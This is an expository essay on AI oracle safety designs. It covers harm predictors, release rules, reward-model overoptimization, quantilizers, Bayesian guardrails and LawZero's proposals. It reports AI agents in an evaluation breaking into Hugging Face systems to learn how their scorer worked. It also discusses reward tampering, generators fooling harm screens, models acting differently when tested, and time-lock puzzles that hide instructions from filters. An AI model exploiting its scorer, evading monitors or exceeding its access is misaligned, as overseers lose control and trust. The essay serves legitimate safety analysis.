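*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

where *α* and *β* are constants fitted to the data, with *β* unrelated to the training strength above. The distance *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's distribution of answers has moved from the original. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at *d* = *e*<sup>*α*/*β* − 1</sup>. At about 2.7 times that distance the formula gives a gain of zero, so any further training would leave the answers worse than they were at the start.

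Gao and colleagues also considered whether random errors could explain the decline. If a score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, then selecting for a high score partly selects for noise. With equal variance in quality and noise, each extra point of score adds half a point of true quality on average, so under this model true quality would never fall. Since it did fall, the small reward models must have made more damaging errors, such as large mistakes about unusual answers.

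Larger reward models and more data gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned very little. More surprisingly, a language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its two scores was almost the same. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who expects a more capable generator to exploit its judge faster. However, Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and both models were far weaker than today's.

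They tried to limit the damage by penalising distance from the original model, but this worked no better than stopping the training early. They warned that this result might depend on the training settings.

Training without an explicit score does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model. The formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT-4's judgments replaced the gold reward. Correcting for answer length did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse. An oracle's engineers would therefore gain little protection by hiding the harm estimates and training the generator on pairs of released and withheld answers.

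Aouad and colleagues returned to the subject in September 2026 to study how much optimization a given amount of data can support. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. A fixed language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons for training the small models. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of another 128 prompts and gave more weight to answers that a small model scored highly.

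They also proved an upper limit on the true improvement in a simplified model:

gain ≤ *σ* √(2 × min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

In this formula, *σ* is the spread in true quality between answers, *K* is the largest KL divergence the developers allow, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, moving the generator further from its starting point can't raise the limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information about which answers are better.

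The experiments matched the predicted slow growth. For the smallest reward models, the square root of ln *M* accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, compared with 57.1% for *M* itself. Because ln *M* accounted for 99.0%, the exact curve is less certain than the slow growth. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of ln *M* by only about 40%.

If harm predictors behave similarly, collecting many more examples of dangerous answers would let engineers safely train a generator only slightly harder against the estimates. However, Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted finished answers, and they leave training a generator to future work. All these studies also measured average quality. One disastrous answer in a million would barely change an average, so a harm predictor could fail while the gold reward was still rising. A 2026 theoretical paper by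 Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. As Aouad and colleagues summarise it, an agent that optimizes an imperfect objective over a large enough set of outcomes will, with high probability, do catastrophically badly.

### Should a system aim for a good grade?

In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader evaluates them have a deeper problem than the grader's accuracy. Suppose engineers want diamonds, so the grader predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce. If the engineers succeed in making the actor seek high grades, it will seek those instead of diamonds. It will search for the plan with the highest grade, even if that is a strange plan whose diamond output the grader vastly overestimates.

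He compared this to a mother who can make her son care either about working hard or about her opinion of how hard he works. While the boy is young, he does his homework either way. As he gets cleverer, the son who cares about her opinion notices that she has a crush on his gym teacher and rates any plan involving the teacher more highly, so he studies less and spends more time in the gym.

Turner was about 95% confident that developers will not train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident that they will not even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor. He also thought it wasteful to build one part of a system to trick another, then work to protect the second from the first.

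Turner's argument is about systems that seek good grades, and training with rewards does not inevitably produce such a system. Training on harm estimates might give a generator safe habits without making it seek low estimates. His argument therefore applies most directly to an oracle whose generator has learned to seek low estimates, and hardly at all to one whose generator never learns from the screen. It also supports keeping answers short. Turner expected few problems with a small set of possible actions, but thought that three paragraphs of English leave enough room for seriously deceptive proposals.

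Other researchers replied that a good grader could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself, and perhaps the actor's whole training history. They added that Turner's alternative, an actor that wants the diamonds themselves, needs reliable grading too. If the actor holds a picture of diamonds in front of a camera during training and the engineers mistakenly reward it, it may learn to want pictures instead. Another criticism was that the argument works mainly against simple graders that nobody updates.

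That last criticism is little reason to trust a fixed harm predictor, because a generator that trains against one has unlimited time to find its errors. Engineers could periodically retrain the predictor on the answers it missed, but they would have to find those answers first. Several graders would be harder to fool than one, though Turner thought the basic conflict would remain. In 2023 work cited by Aouad and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining reward models reduced the exploitation of their errors but didn't eliminate it.

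Turner's alternative is also a poor fit for an oracle. A generator that actually wanted to prevent thefts would have the same reason to lie to the bank's engineer. An oracle's generator should not aim for low harm or low harm estimates, but leave both to the predictor and the release rule.

### A generator that already learned from rewards

The most capable models available as generators have usually already been trained with reinforcement learning. Freezing such a model stops it from learning about the new screen, but does not remove any general tendency it already has to work out what a judge rewards.

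This tendency can be strong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

These agents had tools and worked together on tasks that involved hacking, whereas an oracle's generator can only write text. METR's finding is also an interpretation of behaviour in a single incident. It does not show that a model confined to answering questions would try to deceive a harm predictor, but it does make it risky to assume that a model will ignore how it is scored unless someone asks it to consider that.

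The incident also resembles *reward tampering*, a danger Bengio and colleagues described in 2025, in which an AI gains control of the mechanism that rewards it. They cite a theoretical result that an AI able to tamper maximises its reward by doing so and then protecting its control. If engineers properly isolate an oracle's generator from its scorer, the generator can't reach the scorer's code, so it can raise its score mainly through how it words its answers.

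Suppose 1% of the generator's answers are harmful, as before, but past training has already taught it a reassuring style that makes the predictor miss 20% of them. About 1 in 500 released answers would then be harmful. If the generator behaved consistently, engineers could measure this miss rate and allow for it. But a model that recognises tests might use the style only outside them, which would make the measured rate too low.

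The predictor is somewhat harder to mislead if it takes the source of an answer into account. LawZero's data record who said what and why, so a Predictor could discount a reassuring paragraph from a reward-trained model as it would a software company's assurance that its product is secure. How well this would work depends on whether the records include enough examples of model outputs written to win a judge's approval.

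### Keeping the estimate away from the generator

The simplest protection is to send the harm estimate only to the scaffold, which uses it to release or withhold an answer. Engineers would never calculate how changes to the generator's weights affect the estimate, or use the estimate as a reward. Bengio and colleagues already apply such a rule to the Predictor. They place any agency a task requires, such as creative thought, in code that people can inspect and the Predictor gates. Anyone who adds an outside generator must apply a separate rule to it.

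A generator that isn't allowed to learn which answers pass the screen may keep writing answers that fail. If it writes harmful answers 1% of the time, an accurate screen rejects only 1% of its output. On questions about dangerous viruses, the screen might reject most of its output, and the operator would be under pressure to let the generator learn which answers pass.

A second option is to train the generator only to predict or imitate text. Training then doesn't reward it for getting an answer past the screen, although it may still copy the goals of the people who wrote the text. The screen can also affect training through the data. If engineers train a new generator to imitate released answers, about one in 9,900 of its answers will be harmful, and the same screen would catch almost none of these because they will resemble the ones that the predictor missed. If the engineers keep only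 the released answers that users liked best, they again favour harmful answers that are useful and hard to detect.

A third option is to use LawZero's Explainer, which proposes statements for the Predictor to assess, since the Predictor's training rules already cover it. The Explainer could still learn to exploit the Predictor's mistakes, but the fixed records provide a check that a harm estimate for a new answer lacks. The disadvantage is that the Explainer produces only statements that are true or false. It could suggest that "a filter on negative amounts would stop these transfers", but the bank would still need someone to write the filter.

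Whichever option engineers choose, they can undo it by comparing generators only on how many answers pass the screen. Suppose two frozen generators each get 99.9% of their answers through. The first writes harmful answers 0.1% of the time, and the predictor catches 99% of them. The second writes them 1% of the time, and the predictor catches only 10%. The second releases about 900 times as many harmful answers, but the two have the same pass rate. A third generator also writes harmful answers 1% of the time, but the predictor catches half of them, so only 99.5% of its answers pass. An operator who compares pass rates will prefer the second generator to the third, even though the second releases more harmful answers. To compare generators properly, the operator needs people, or a judge with different weaknesses from the predictor's, to check the answers that passed.

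## Do the parts together form an agent?

A procedure that rolls three ten-sided dice, tries the resulting number on a safe with a three-digit combination, and repeats until the door opens takes about 1,000 attempts on average. The dice rolls don't depend on the combination, and the lock only responds to the number. But the procedure as a whole passes the test for outcome-seeking, because if somebody changes the combination, it ends on a different number and still opens the safe.

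An oracle's scaffold can combine a generator and a harm predictor. Some release rules select answers for their effects far more strongly than other rules do.

### How strongly does each rule select?

One measure of a rule's strength is the largest factor by which it can multiply the probability of any single answer. Let *g*(*a*) be the probability that the generator writes the answer *a* to a particular question, and let *p* be the share of its answers that pass the harm screen.

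With a *veto*, the generator writes one answer and the scaffold either releases it or abstains. Readers get an answer *a* only if the generator writes it and the scaffold releases it, so the probability that they get *a* can't exceed *g*(*a*), the probability that the generator writes it. Abstention is the only outcome that a veto can make more likely. LawZero's guardrail applies this kind of veto to the Predictor's own answers.

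A scaffold could instead ask the generator to try again until an answer passes. If *a* passes, readers may get it on the first attempt, or on the second after one failure, and so on. The total probability is

*g*(*a*) + (1 − *p*)*g*(*a*) + (1 − *p*)²*g*(*a*) + … = *g*(*a*)/*p*

If 90% of answers pass, redrawing makes each of them 1.11 times as likely, which is hardly more than a veto does.

Redrawing has a much stronger effect on dangerous questions, where few answers pass. Suppose every candidate answer to a question carries a 1% chance of theft and the limit is 0.1%. If the predictor's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, about 1% of the candidates will pass, all of them by mistake. With a veto, the reader gets no answer 99 times in 100, whereas redrawing continues until it releases one of the mistakes, which takes about a hundred attempts on average.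 Engineers can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts. A limit of three, for example, at most triples the chance of releasing a mistake compared with a veto.

Under a third rule, the generator writes *n* candidates and the scaffold releases the one with the lowest harm estimate. The scaffold can release *a* only if at least one candidate is *a*, and the chance of that is at most *n* × *g*(*a*). With 1,000 candidates, a rare answer can become up to 1,000 times as likely. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an upper bound of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* on the KL divergence between the released answers and the generator's own, which is 5.9 for 1,000 candidates. Redrawing with a 90% pass rate gives a divergence of 0.1.

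The benefit of adding candidates grows slowly. If the estimates for different candidates follow a normal distribution, the lowest of *n* is on average at most √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations below the mean. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this standard result to analyse this kind of selection. The limit is 3.7 standard deviations for a thousand candidates and 5.3 for a million. Going from a thousand candidates to a million therefore improves the estimate modestly but raises the cap on the probability of any rare answer a thousandfold.

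Finally, a scaffold could search all possible answers for the one with the lowest harm estimate. There is then no limit on how much more likely the scaffold can make an answer than it would be from the generator alone. Even if the generator would write that answer only once in 10<sup>30</sup> attempts, the scaffold would release it every time.

The case of the bank's engineer illustrates these factors. A false "no" leads to the fewest thefts in this case because repair plans leak. The generator writes the false "no" once in 10,000 attempts and is otherwise honest, and the predictor makes no mistakes. The false "no" passes the screen, as do 90% of all answers.

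| Release rule | Largest factor for any answer | With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 1,000 | Chance that the engineer gets the false "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto, then abstain | 1 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Redraw until an answer passes | 1/*p* | 1.11 | 1 in 9,000 |
| Least harmful of *n* | *n* | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| Search all answers for the least harmful | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | 100% |

If the bank stops the leaks, the truth leads to fewer thefts than the lie. The engineer's chance of getting the lie stays the same under the veto and redrawing, as long as both answers still pass. That chance falls to almost nothing when the scaffold picks the least harmful of 1,000 candidates, and to zero when it searches all answers.

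All four rules meet the test for outcome-seeking in some circumstances, because each uses an estimate of what an answer will cause. A veto responds only when an answer crosses the limit, and it either gives that answer or gives none. Redrawing also responds only at the limit, but it replaces the blocked answer with another. The two rules that select the lowest estimate respond to any change in the ranking, even among answers well within the limit.

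### Where does the danger come from?

These limits would be most useful with a generator that people already trusted. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) introduced an example of this approach, Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*. Taylor, a research fellow at the institute, was concerned about systems that pursue a stated goal as hard as possible, such as one that makes money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

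A quantilizer ranks the actions that a trusted source might take, then picks at random from, say, the best 10%. No action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the source, so the expected harm is at most ten times the source's. According to a comment on the forum post *Explained simply: Quantilizers*, this helps when people know a safe way of acting but know almost nothing about the harms they want to avoid.

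*Quantilizers and Generative Models* observes that sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model is a natural way to build a quantilizer. An oracle that redraws answers until one passes the veto does this with its own generator. But the quantilizer guarantee is useful only if the generator rarely produces harmful answers, and an oracle's generator may produce them often. If it produces a disastrous answer 90% of the time and the predictor misses the danger, a veto with a factor of 1 still leaves a 90% chance of disaster.

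*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay published under the name Veedrac, argues that the danger lies in how good a system's answers are, whatever its motives. Its hypothetical example is a text predictor with no memory, no wants and no sense of itself as a particular machine. A user asks how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the predictor suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it writes a short program that prompts the predictor for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

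In the story, the user reads the program and declines to run it. Veedrac then describes what might have followed. Copies of the model are badly coordinated, so they write code to keep track of time and record results, and they shut down the less organised copies. Simple scripts and the model together form an agent, while the model remains the same text predictor. It wrote the first program only because such a program is a good answer to the question. Forbidding the model to call itself doesn't help much, because it can recommend calling a different model.

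A commenter on the essay's Alignment Forum page wrote that the claim that agency is independent of optimization power is clearly false under any reasonable definition of the two, and that the essay mostly offers an intuition presented as an argument. The story does rest on many assumptions, including that the programs work well enough to improve themselves. It also depends on somebody running the code. An agent that wanted the code to run would try to persuade the user to run it, and Veedrac concedes that the user would then find it harder to refuse.

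These objections don't refute the narrower point that a very good answer can be dangerous even if the system that wrote it has no goal. The user may supply the goal by asking for something better and acting on the reply. An oracle that screens its answers has one defence that the model in the story lacks, because its predictor can forecast what would happen if the user received the program, and the scaffold can withhold it.

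### Agency that people can read

Bengio and colleagues accept that the complete system may be an agent even if the Predictor isn't, and describe the guarded Predictor as "intentionally consequence-sensitive".

They propose keeping any goal in the scaffold's code and requiring every choice the scaffold makes to follow explicit, audited criteria. The scaffold may search the web or query a database for the Predictor, but only to make the answer to the current question more accurate. New documents must first go through contextualization.

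A goal written in code has an advantage over one hidden in a network's weights, because an auditor can find the line that expresses it and an engineer can delete that line. But other people can also change the code for the worse. In his interview with Wiblin, Bengio said that somebody who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the system to fend for itself.

Reading a criterion also doesn't reveal what it will select. "Release the candidate with the lowest estimated chance of theft" is short and explicit, yet it selects an answer that deceives the bank's engineer. Bengio and colleagues list the Predictor's harm estimates among the acceptable criteria for choosing between candidate outputs, and set no limit on the number of candidates. An audit would be more informative if it also recorded how many candidates the scaffold compares and how often it redraws, since these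 determine how strongly the rule can influence which answer is released.

Stronger selection also requires a more careful definition of the harm. Bengio and colleagues say that defining it well enough to withstand optimization pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They add that their definition needn't be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. This is reasonable for a veto. Suppose the definition covers theft but omits the damage from closing the bank's online service. A veto will then let through an alarming answer that leads the bank to close the service, but only when the generator happens to write one. A scaffold that searches for the lowest chance of theft will favor such an answer, because a closed service has the fewest thefts.

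### Choosing which forecast comes true

Even a scaffold that only publishes forecasts sometimes has to choose between outcomes. In the bank run example, a scaffold that chooses the self-consistent forecast with less predicted harm publishes 0.05, and the bank probably survives. If it instead chose the forecast with the best expected score, it would publish 0.99 and ruin the bank.

This is only slight steering, because the scaffold chooses between two honest forecasts and can't produce a third. The effect may still be large, and no rule avoids it. The Predictor predicts the consequences of each forecast, and the people who write the rule decide which consequences count.

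When no forecast would be accurate once published, Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold can publish the one that comes closest. In the intensive care example, the patient gets extra care only if the forecast risk of death is above 70%, and that care cuts the actual risk from 90% to 20%. Publishing 70% leaves a gap of 20 percentage points between the forecast and the actual risk, while any higher figure leaves a gap of more than 50. The scaffold would therefore publish 70%, and the patient would get ordinary care and probably die.

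The guardrail wouldn't block the 70% figure, even if the harm it guards against is the patient's death, because abstaining would also lead to ordinary care and so publishing adds no risk. If the rule instead selected the answer with less predicted harm, the scaffold would publish a figure such as 71%, which would be badly wrong as a forecast but would save most such patients. The seemingly technical choice to minimise the gap therefore determines who gets treatment in this case.

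### Many small risks

Small increases in risk can add up even when the harm starts out very rare. Suppose its probability is one in a million and 1,000 answers each add 0.01 to its log-odds. With a guardrail threshold α of 0.5, every answer passes easily. If the increases add up, the total is 10:

−13.82 + 1,000 × 0.01 = −3.82

This is a probability of about 2%. Most of the increase comes after the halfway point. After 500 answers, the probability is only about one in 6,700, so an operator who checked then might see little reason for concern.

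The total increase may not equal the sum of the separate increases. If all 1,000 answers give a thief the same information, the total may be close to that of a single answer. If each contains one part of a method that works only when complete, the total may be far larger than the sum of the separate estimates. Including earlier answers in the context helps with the second case, because the Predictor's estimate can then reflect that the next answer would complete the method. Bengio and colleagues make including them optional.

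The scaffold enforces only the threshold α for each release. *A*<sub>safe</sub>, the limit for the whole deployment, is a standard for judging the system. With *A*<sub>safe</sub> set at 1, the 1,000 answers exceed the limit tenfold without triggering the guardrail.

The two measures can also disagree because they make different comparisons. For each release, the formula changes one output and keeps the scaffold's rule for all other queries. Suppose two people ask about the bank's flaw at the same moment, and either answer would be enough for thieves. If the Predictor predicts that the scaffold will release both answers, withholding only one makes no difference to the estimated risk, so both pass. Together they raise the chance of theft from 0.003 to 0.30, an increase of 4.96 in log-odds that neither estimate includes. If the Predictor instead predicts that the scaffold will withhold both,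 releasing either one would be dangerous, so the scaffold withholds both. The forecasts can be correct in either case.

Bengio and colleagues do not prove the link between the two limits, and say that anyone who deploys the system must establish it. If the increases add, dividing an *A*<sub>safe</sub> of 1 evenly over 1,000 answers allows 0.001 each. The Predictor would then have to detect a rise in the probability of a theft from 0.3% to 0.3003%. Subtracting only each answer's own estimated risk from a running budget would waste less, since most answers would use almost none of it. However, an attacker could use up the budget with slightly risky questions and leave the bank's engineer without answers.

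Resetting the budget after each conversation would avoid that problem, but the thief would still remember what he learned in the previous one. Bengio and colleagues leave these schemes to future work, along with the question of whether several interacting Predictors would be safe.

### When silence tells the thief what he wants

An abstention is also an output, and people react to it. Suppose the oracle usually says "no" when the bank's software has no flaw, and withholds its answer when there is one. A thief initially thinks a flaw has a 10% probability. He knows that the oracle abstains 95% of the time if there is a flaw and 2% of the time if there isn't. When he gets no answer, the probability of a flaw becomes

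(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.84

The oracle has told the user most of what they wanted to know. To prevent this, the scaffold would have to decide whether to abstain based on the question alone, and so would refuse to give many harmless answers.

The guardrail may respond to the leak by releasing the full answer. If silence alone raises the chance of theft to 0.25 and a full answer raises it to 0.30, the difference in log-odds is only 0.25, below the threshold of 0.5. *A*<sub>safe</sub> instead uses as its baseline an oracle that never answers anything, and whose silence therefore reveals nothing. Compared with that baseline, either silence or the full answer is far more dangerous.

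Withholding an answer can also do harm by depriving people of help. The formula accounts for this only when it measures the harm in question. If an answer helps the bank stop a theft in progress, the estimated chance of theft is lower with the answer than without it, so the scaffold releases the answer. But if the designers defined *H* to cover only theft, the guardrail may withhold an answer that slightly helps thieves, even if the bank needs it to restore a hospital's payments.

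### Agents built on the Predictor

LawZero intends to build agents as well as oracles. In the interview with Wiblin, recorded in April 2026, Bengio said that the world is demanding agents, and that his next step after the guardrail is an agentic Scientist AI. The scaffold would query the honest Predictor for the probability that an action achieves both a user's goal and a safety goal, and would use the answers to choose actions. Bengio expected modified training to provide the same kind of guarantees as for the Predictor.

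The July paper doesn't prove this, and it warns that its analysis wouldn't cover a Predictor trained on feedback from its own actions. The proposed agent would seek outcomes by design, so a guarantee for it would have to cover how it chooses actions as well as how it predicts their results.

Much depends on how the scaffold uses the estimates to choose an action. If it takes the action with the highest estimate, its search is again unrestricted, and it will favour actions whose danger the Predictor underestimates. It could instead have a generator propose actions one at a time and accept each with a probability equal to its estimate, stopping at the first acceptance. No action would then be more than 1/*s* times as likely as under the generator alone, where *s* is the average estimate across the generator's proposals. If proposals succeed 20% of the time, this factor is at most five, but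 if only one in a million would achieve the goal, it could be a million. Ambitious goals therefore require strong selection even from a cautious scaffold, which supports Veedrac's view that the danger comes with the quality of the results.

Combining the two goals in one estimate creates another problem. Suppose one action has a 90% chance of achieving the user's goal and a 90% chance of being safe, while another has chances of 70% and 99.9%. If the goals are independent, the joint probabilities are 81% and about 70%, so an agent that maximises the joint probability picks the first action, despite its 10% chance of being unsafe. A separate limit on the safety risk, set below 10%, would rule that action out.

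An agent also can't always fall back on doing nothing. If the guardrail stops it halfway through moving the bank's accounts to new software, customers may lose access to their money. Bengio and colleagues say such a system needs a conservative default action or policy. Here the default might be to restore the old software, and the Predictor would have to estimate the harm from that too.

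## Can a fixed predictor judge the harm of an answer well enough?

Every release rule relies on the harm predictor's estimates. If those estimates are poor, the operator will want better ones, and the obvious ways to get them undo the separation. Engineers could score the predictor on what its released answers caused, which would give it an incentive to influence the results. They could let it experiment on people or computer systems, which would require it to choose actions. Or they could build it from the same network as the generator, which would make both miss the same harms. A fixed, separate predictor is likely to stay that way only if it is accurate enough without these changes.

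### The most worrying plausible theory

The evidence often fits several theories that disagree about how much harm an answer would do. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) asked how a guardrail can limit the true probability of harm when nobody knows which theory is true. They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right. A majority vote could overrule that member. Always deferring to the member who predicts the most harm would be safe, but it would let one implausible theory block everything. Their method weights each warning by its plausibility.

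Suppose somebody asks about the flaw in the bank's software, and three theories fit what the predictor knows:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of theft if the answer is released | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank will repair the flaw within hours | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| The repair will take weeks | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.027 |
| An employee is working with thieves | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.0095 |

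The products add up to 0.0455, which is the average estimate over all three theories. The cautious method picks the theory with the largest product, here the slow repair, and uses its estimate of 0.30. With a limit of 0.1, a guardrail that uses the average would release the answer, while one that uses the cautious method would withhold it.

The first bound applies when the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source. As they accumulate, the posterior probability of the true theory approaches one, provided that the true theory is on the list and has a prior above zero. Let *P*\* be the posterior of the true theory and *h*\* its probability of harm, and let *P*′ and *h*′ be the same quantities for the cautious theory. Once the true theory has the highest posterior,

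*P*\* × *h*\* ≤ *P*′ × *h*′ ≤ *P*\* × *h*′

The first step holds because the cautious theory has the largest product, and the second holds because the true theory has the largest posterior. Dividing by *P*\* gives *h*\* ≤ *h*′, so the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

The bound doesn't show how much data this takes. In the example, if an employee is working with thieves, the true chance of theft is 0.95, so the cautious estimate of 0.30 is far too low.

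### When each observation depends on the last

Real records are rarely independent. Thieves, for example, change their methods when the bank reacts. When records depend on each other, the true theory may never become the most probable one. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use the weaker fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. They compare the inverse of that posterior to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. Such a price has at most a 5% chance of ever rising twentyfold, so the posterior has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to a twentieth of its prior.

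The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. (This α is unrelated to the threshold in LawZero's guardrail.) It then uses the highest harm estimate among the kept theories. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always among those kept, and the estimate is never too low.

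In the bank example, an α of 0.05 keeps the first two theories and drops the dishonest-employee theory, for an estimate of 0.30. An α of 0.005 keeps all three and raises the estimate to 0.95. If the true theory started with a prior of 0.2, the estimate is guaranteed to be safe with a probability of only about 75% when α is 0.05, and about 97.5% when α is 0.005. A looser bound in the same paper divides the largest product by δ times the true theory's prior. With a δ of 0.05, that bound is 2.7 here, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1.

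The guarantee requires excessive caution. If each extra bit of length halves a theory's prior, a true theory 100 bits long has a prior of about 10<sup>−30</sup>, and α must be smaller still. A false theory that predicts danger everywhere then stays in consideration until the evidence against it is overwhelming. One that differs from the truth only about some unprecedented danger may never be ruled out, because no record contradicts it. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit this caution, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

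### The exploding bandit

The test of the guardrails used a game with ten levers. Each lever has ten features that are either on or off, and a hidden list determines which features count towards the reward. A lever's average reward is the number of listed features it has on, and random noise is added to the reward from each pull. The agent can see the features but not the list. It starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely, updates these probabilities after every pull, and favours levers with a high expected reward.

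If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. Since the threshold is close to the typical average reward of the best lever, the most profitable levers are also the most dangerous. Each guardrail blocks any lever whose estimated chance of causing an explosion is above a limit. The game also ends after 25 pulls or if the guardrail blocks all ten levers.

Over 10,000 games, a guardrail that knew the hidden list had almost no explosions when the limit was strict enough, but many when the limit was 0.1. Twenty-five pulls with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. A guardrail that averaged over the lists had no explosions at strict limits and frequent ones at looser limits, and it generally earned less than the one that knew the list.

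With a small α, the cautious guardrail rejected nearly every lever, so it had few explosions but earned little. With an α near one, it rarely rejected anything, and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it performed much like averaging, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. A 95% guarantee would have required an α below about 0.00005, because each list had a prior of one in 1,024.

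A separate check compared the cautious estimates with the true risks. With a large α, the estimates were high enough more often than the theory guaranteed. But they were usually too low for levers with a true risk of 0.5, and the good overall result came from the less dangerous levers. Tests of a harm predictor should therefore report its accuracy on dangerous answers separately.

LawZero's 2026 Predictor approximates an average over theories, so its guardrail is closer to the averaging guardrail, although it compares releasing an answer with abstaining. The game gives no strong reason to prefer the cautious method at moderate settings. The game was also an easy case, because the true list was always among the 1,024 candidates and a computer could compute every posterior exactly. A real predictor would be a neural network that only approximates the posterior, and the 2024 paper leaves open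 how to correct for the network's errors.

Even an exact posterior may miss a danger that isn't recorded in the data. Bengio and colleagues (2026) say their theorems don't settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

### Why answers are harder to judge than actions

To judge an answer, the predictor has to forecast how far it will spread as well as what it would allow a reader to do. Unlike a lever that explodes as soon as somebody pulls it, an answer does nothing until somebody uses it, and its text doesn't reveal who that will be. Suppose one reader in 10,000 is able and willing to exploit the bank's flaw. If one person reads the answer, the chance that a thief has it is 0.01%. If that person posts it where 5,000 others read it, the chance rises to about 39%.

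Answers that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together, and there are too many combinations to check. With 1,000 released answers, there are about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. Different people may hold the pieces, and some pieces may come from a library rather than the oracle. The scaffold can no longer withdraw the other pieces by the time the last one reveals the danger.

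Some effects take years to appear. For example, advice on how to run a bank's security department can leave the department short of skilled staff a decade later. Few records link an answer to such a result, because many other things happen in the meantime. Waiting for the result would give the next predictor a clearer example, but by then the people who needed the answer would have acted on it long ago.

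Distant effects also make the guardrail's formula sensitive to the period it covers. Suppose an answer adds a 1% chance of theft during the next month. If the chance was 0.3% without the answer, the log-odds rise by about 1.5, and a threshold of 0.5 blocks the answer. If the designers ask about theft within ten years, and the chance was already 50%, the same answer raises the log-odds by only 0.02 and passes. A short period would miss the slow decline of the security department, and a long one makes immediate dangers look negligible. Designers could ask about several periods and block an answer that fails any of them.

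### What should count as harm?

LawZero leaves it to people to specify the harmful event, including the period. The 2024 paper also takes the specification as given, possibly in ordinary language, and allows its meaning to differ between theories. If the bank's rule is "no damage to customers", a two-day loss of service might count as damage under some theories but not others. An averaging guardrail weights each reading by its probability, while the cautious one tends to use the stricter reading if it is plausible enough.

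More data will settle the question only if they contain evidence about what the designers meant. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a process that produces information about harm, but they leave building it to future work. They consider labeling enough examples by hand impractical.

Even perfectly accurate labels leave an ambiguity. Suppose the bank's fraud department records every theft. "A theft happened" and "the department recorded a theft" then fit the data equally well, and more records of the same kind can't separate them. If the department ever misses a theft, the second reading will fit the data better, even though it is wrong. Under that reading, an answer that explained how to steal without leaving a record would look harmless. The cautious guardrail offers some protection, because with a small enough α it keeps both readings as long as the recording works. It can then treat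 interference with the records as a harm in itself and try to prevent the first instance.

Other harms depend on contested values. Bengio and colleagues limit their case for the Predictor's accuracy to claims that are definitely true or false, and do not guarantee that it would converge on moral truth. The claim that an answer will corrupt public debate may not be definitely true or false, unlike the claim that somebody will steal from a customer. Designers could substitute something measurable, such as the share of voters who believe a particular falsehood, but this would not protect against the rest of what worried them.

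### Harm that no filter can detect

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) argues that filters outside a model can't make it safe in general. Its main proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, a message that its author can lock quickly but that takes others a set amount of computing time to open, even with many computers running at once.

A standard puzzle asks for the remainder when a number *r* is squared *t* times in succession and the result is divided by *n*, the product of two secret primes. Take *n* = 7 × 11 = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. An outsider has to square ten times, keeping the remainder each time, and gets 16. The puzzle's author knows the primes, so they can divide the exponent, 2<sup>10</sup>, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and use the remainder, 4, as the exponent instead. This gives 2<sup>4</sup>, which is also 16. Real puzzles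 use enormous primes and a very large *t*.

Ball and colleagues show that a locked instruction can be hidden in the choice among many innocent phrasings of a prompt. A model with enough computing time unlocks the instruction and follows it, while a filter that runs much faster can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter has no access to the model's internals, and that it must let nearly all innocent prompts through. It also uses a model built specifically to check for locked instructions.

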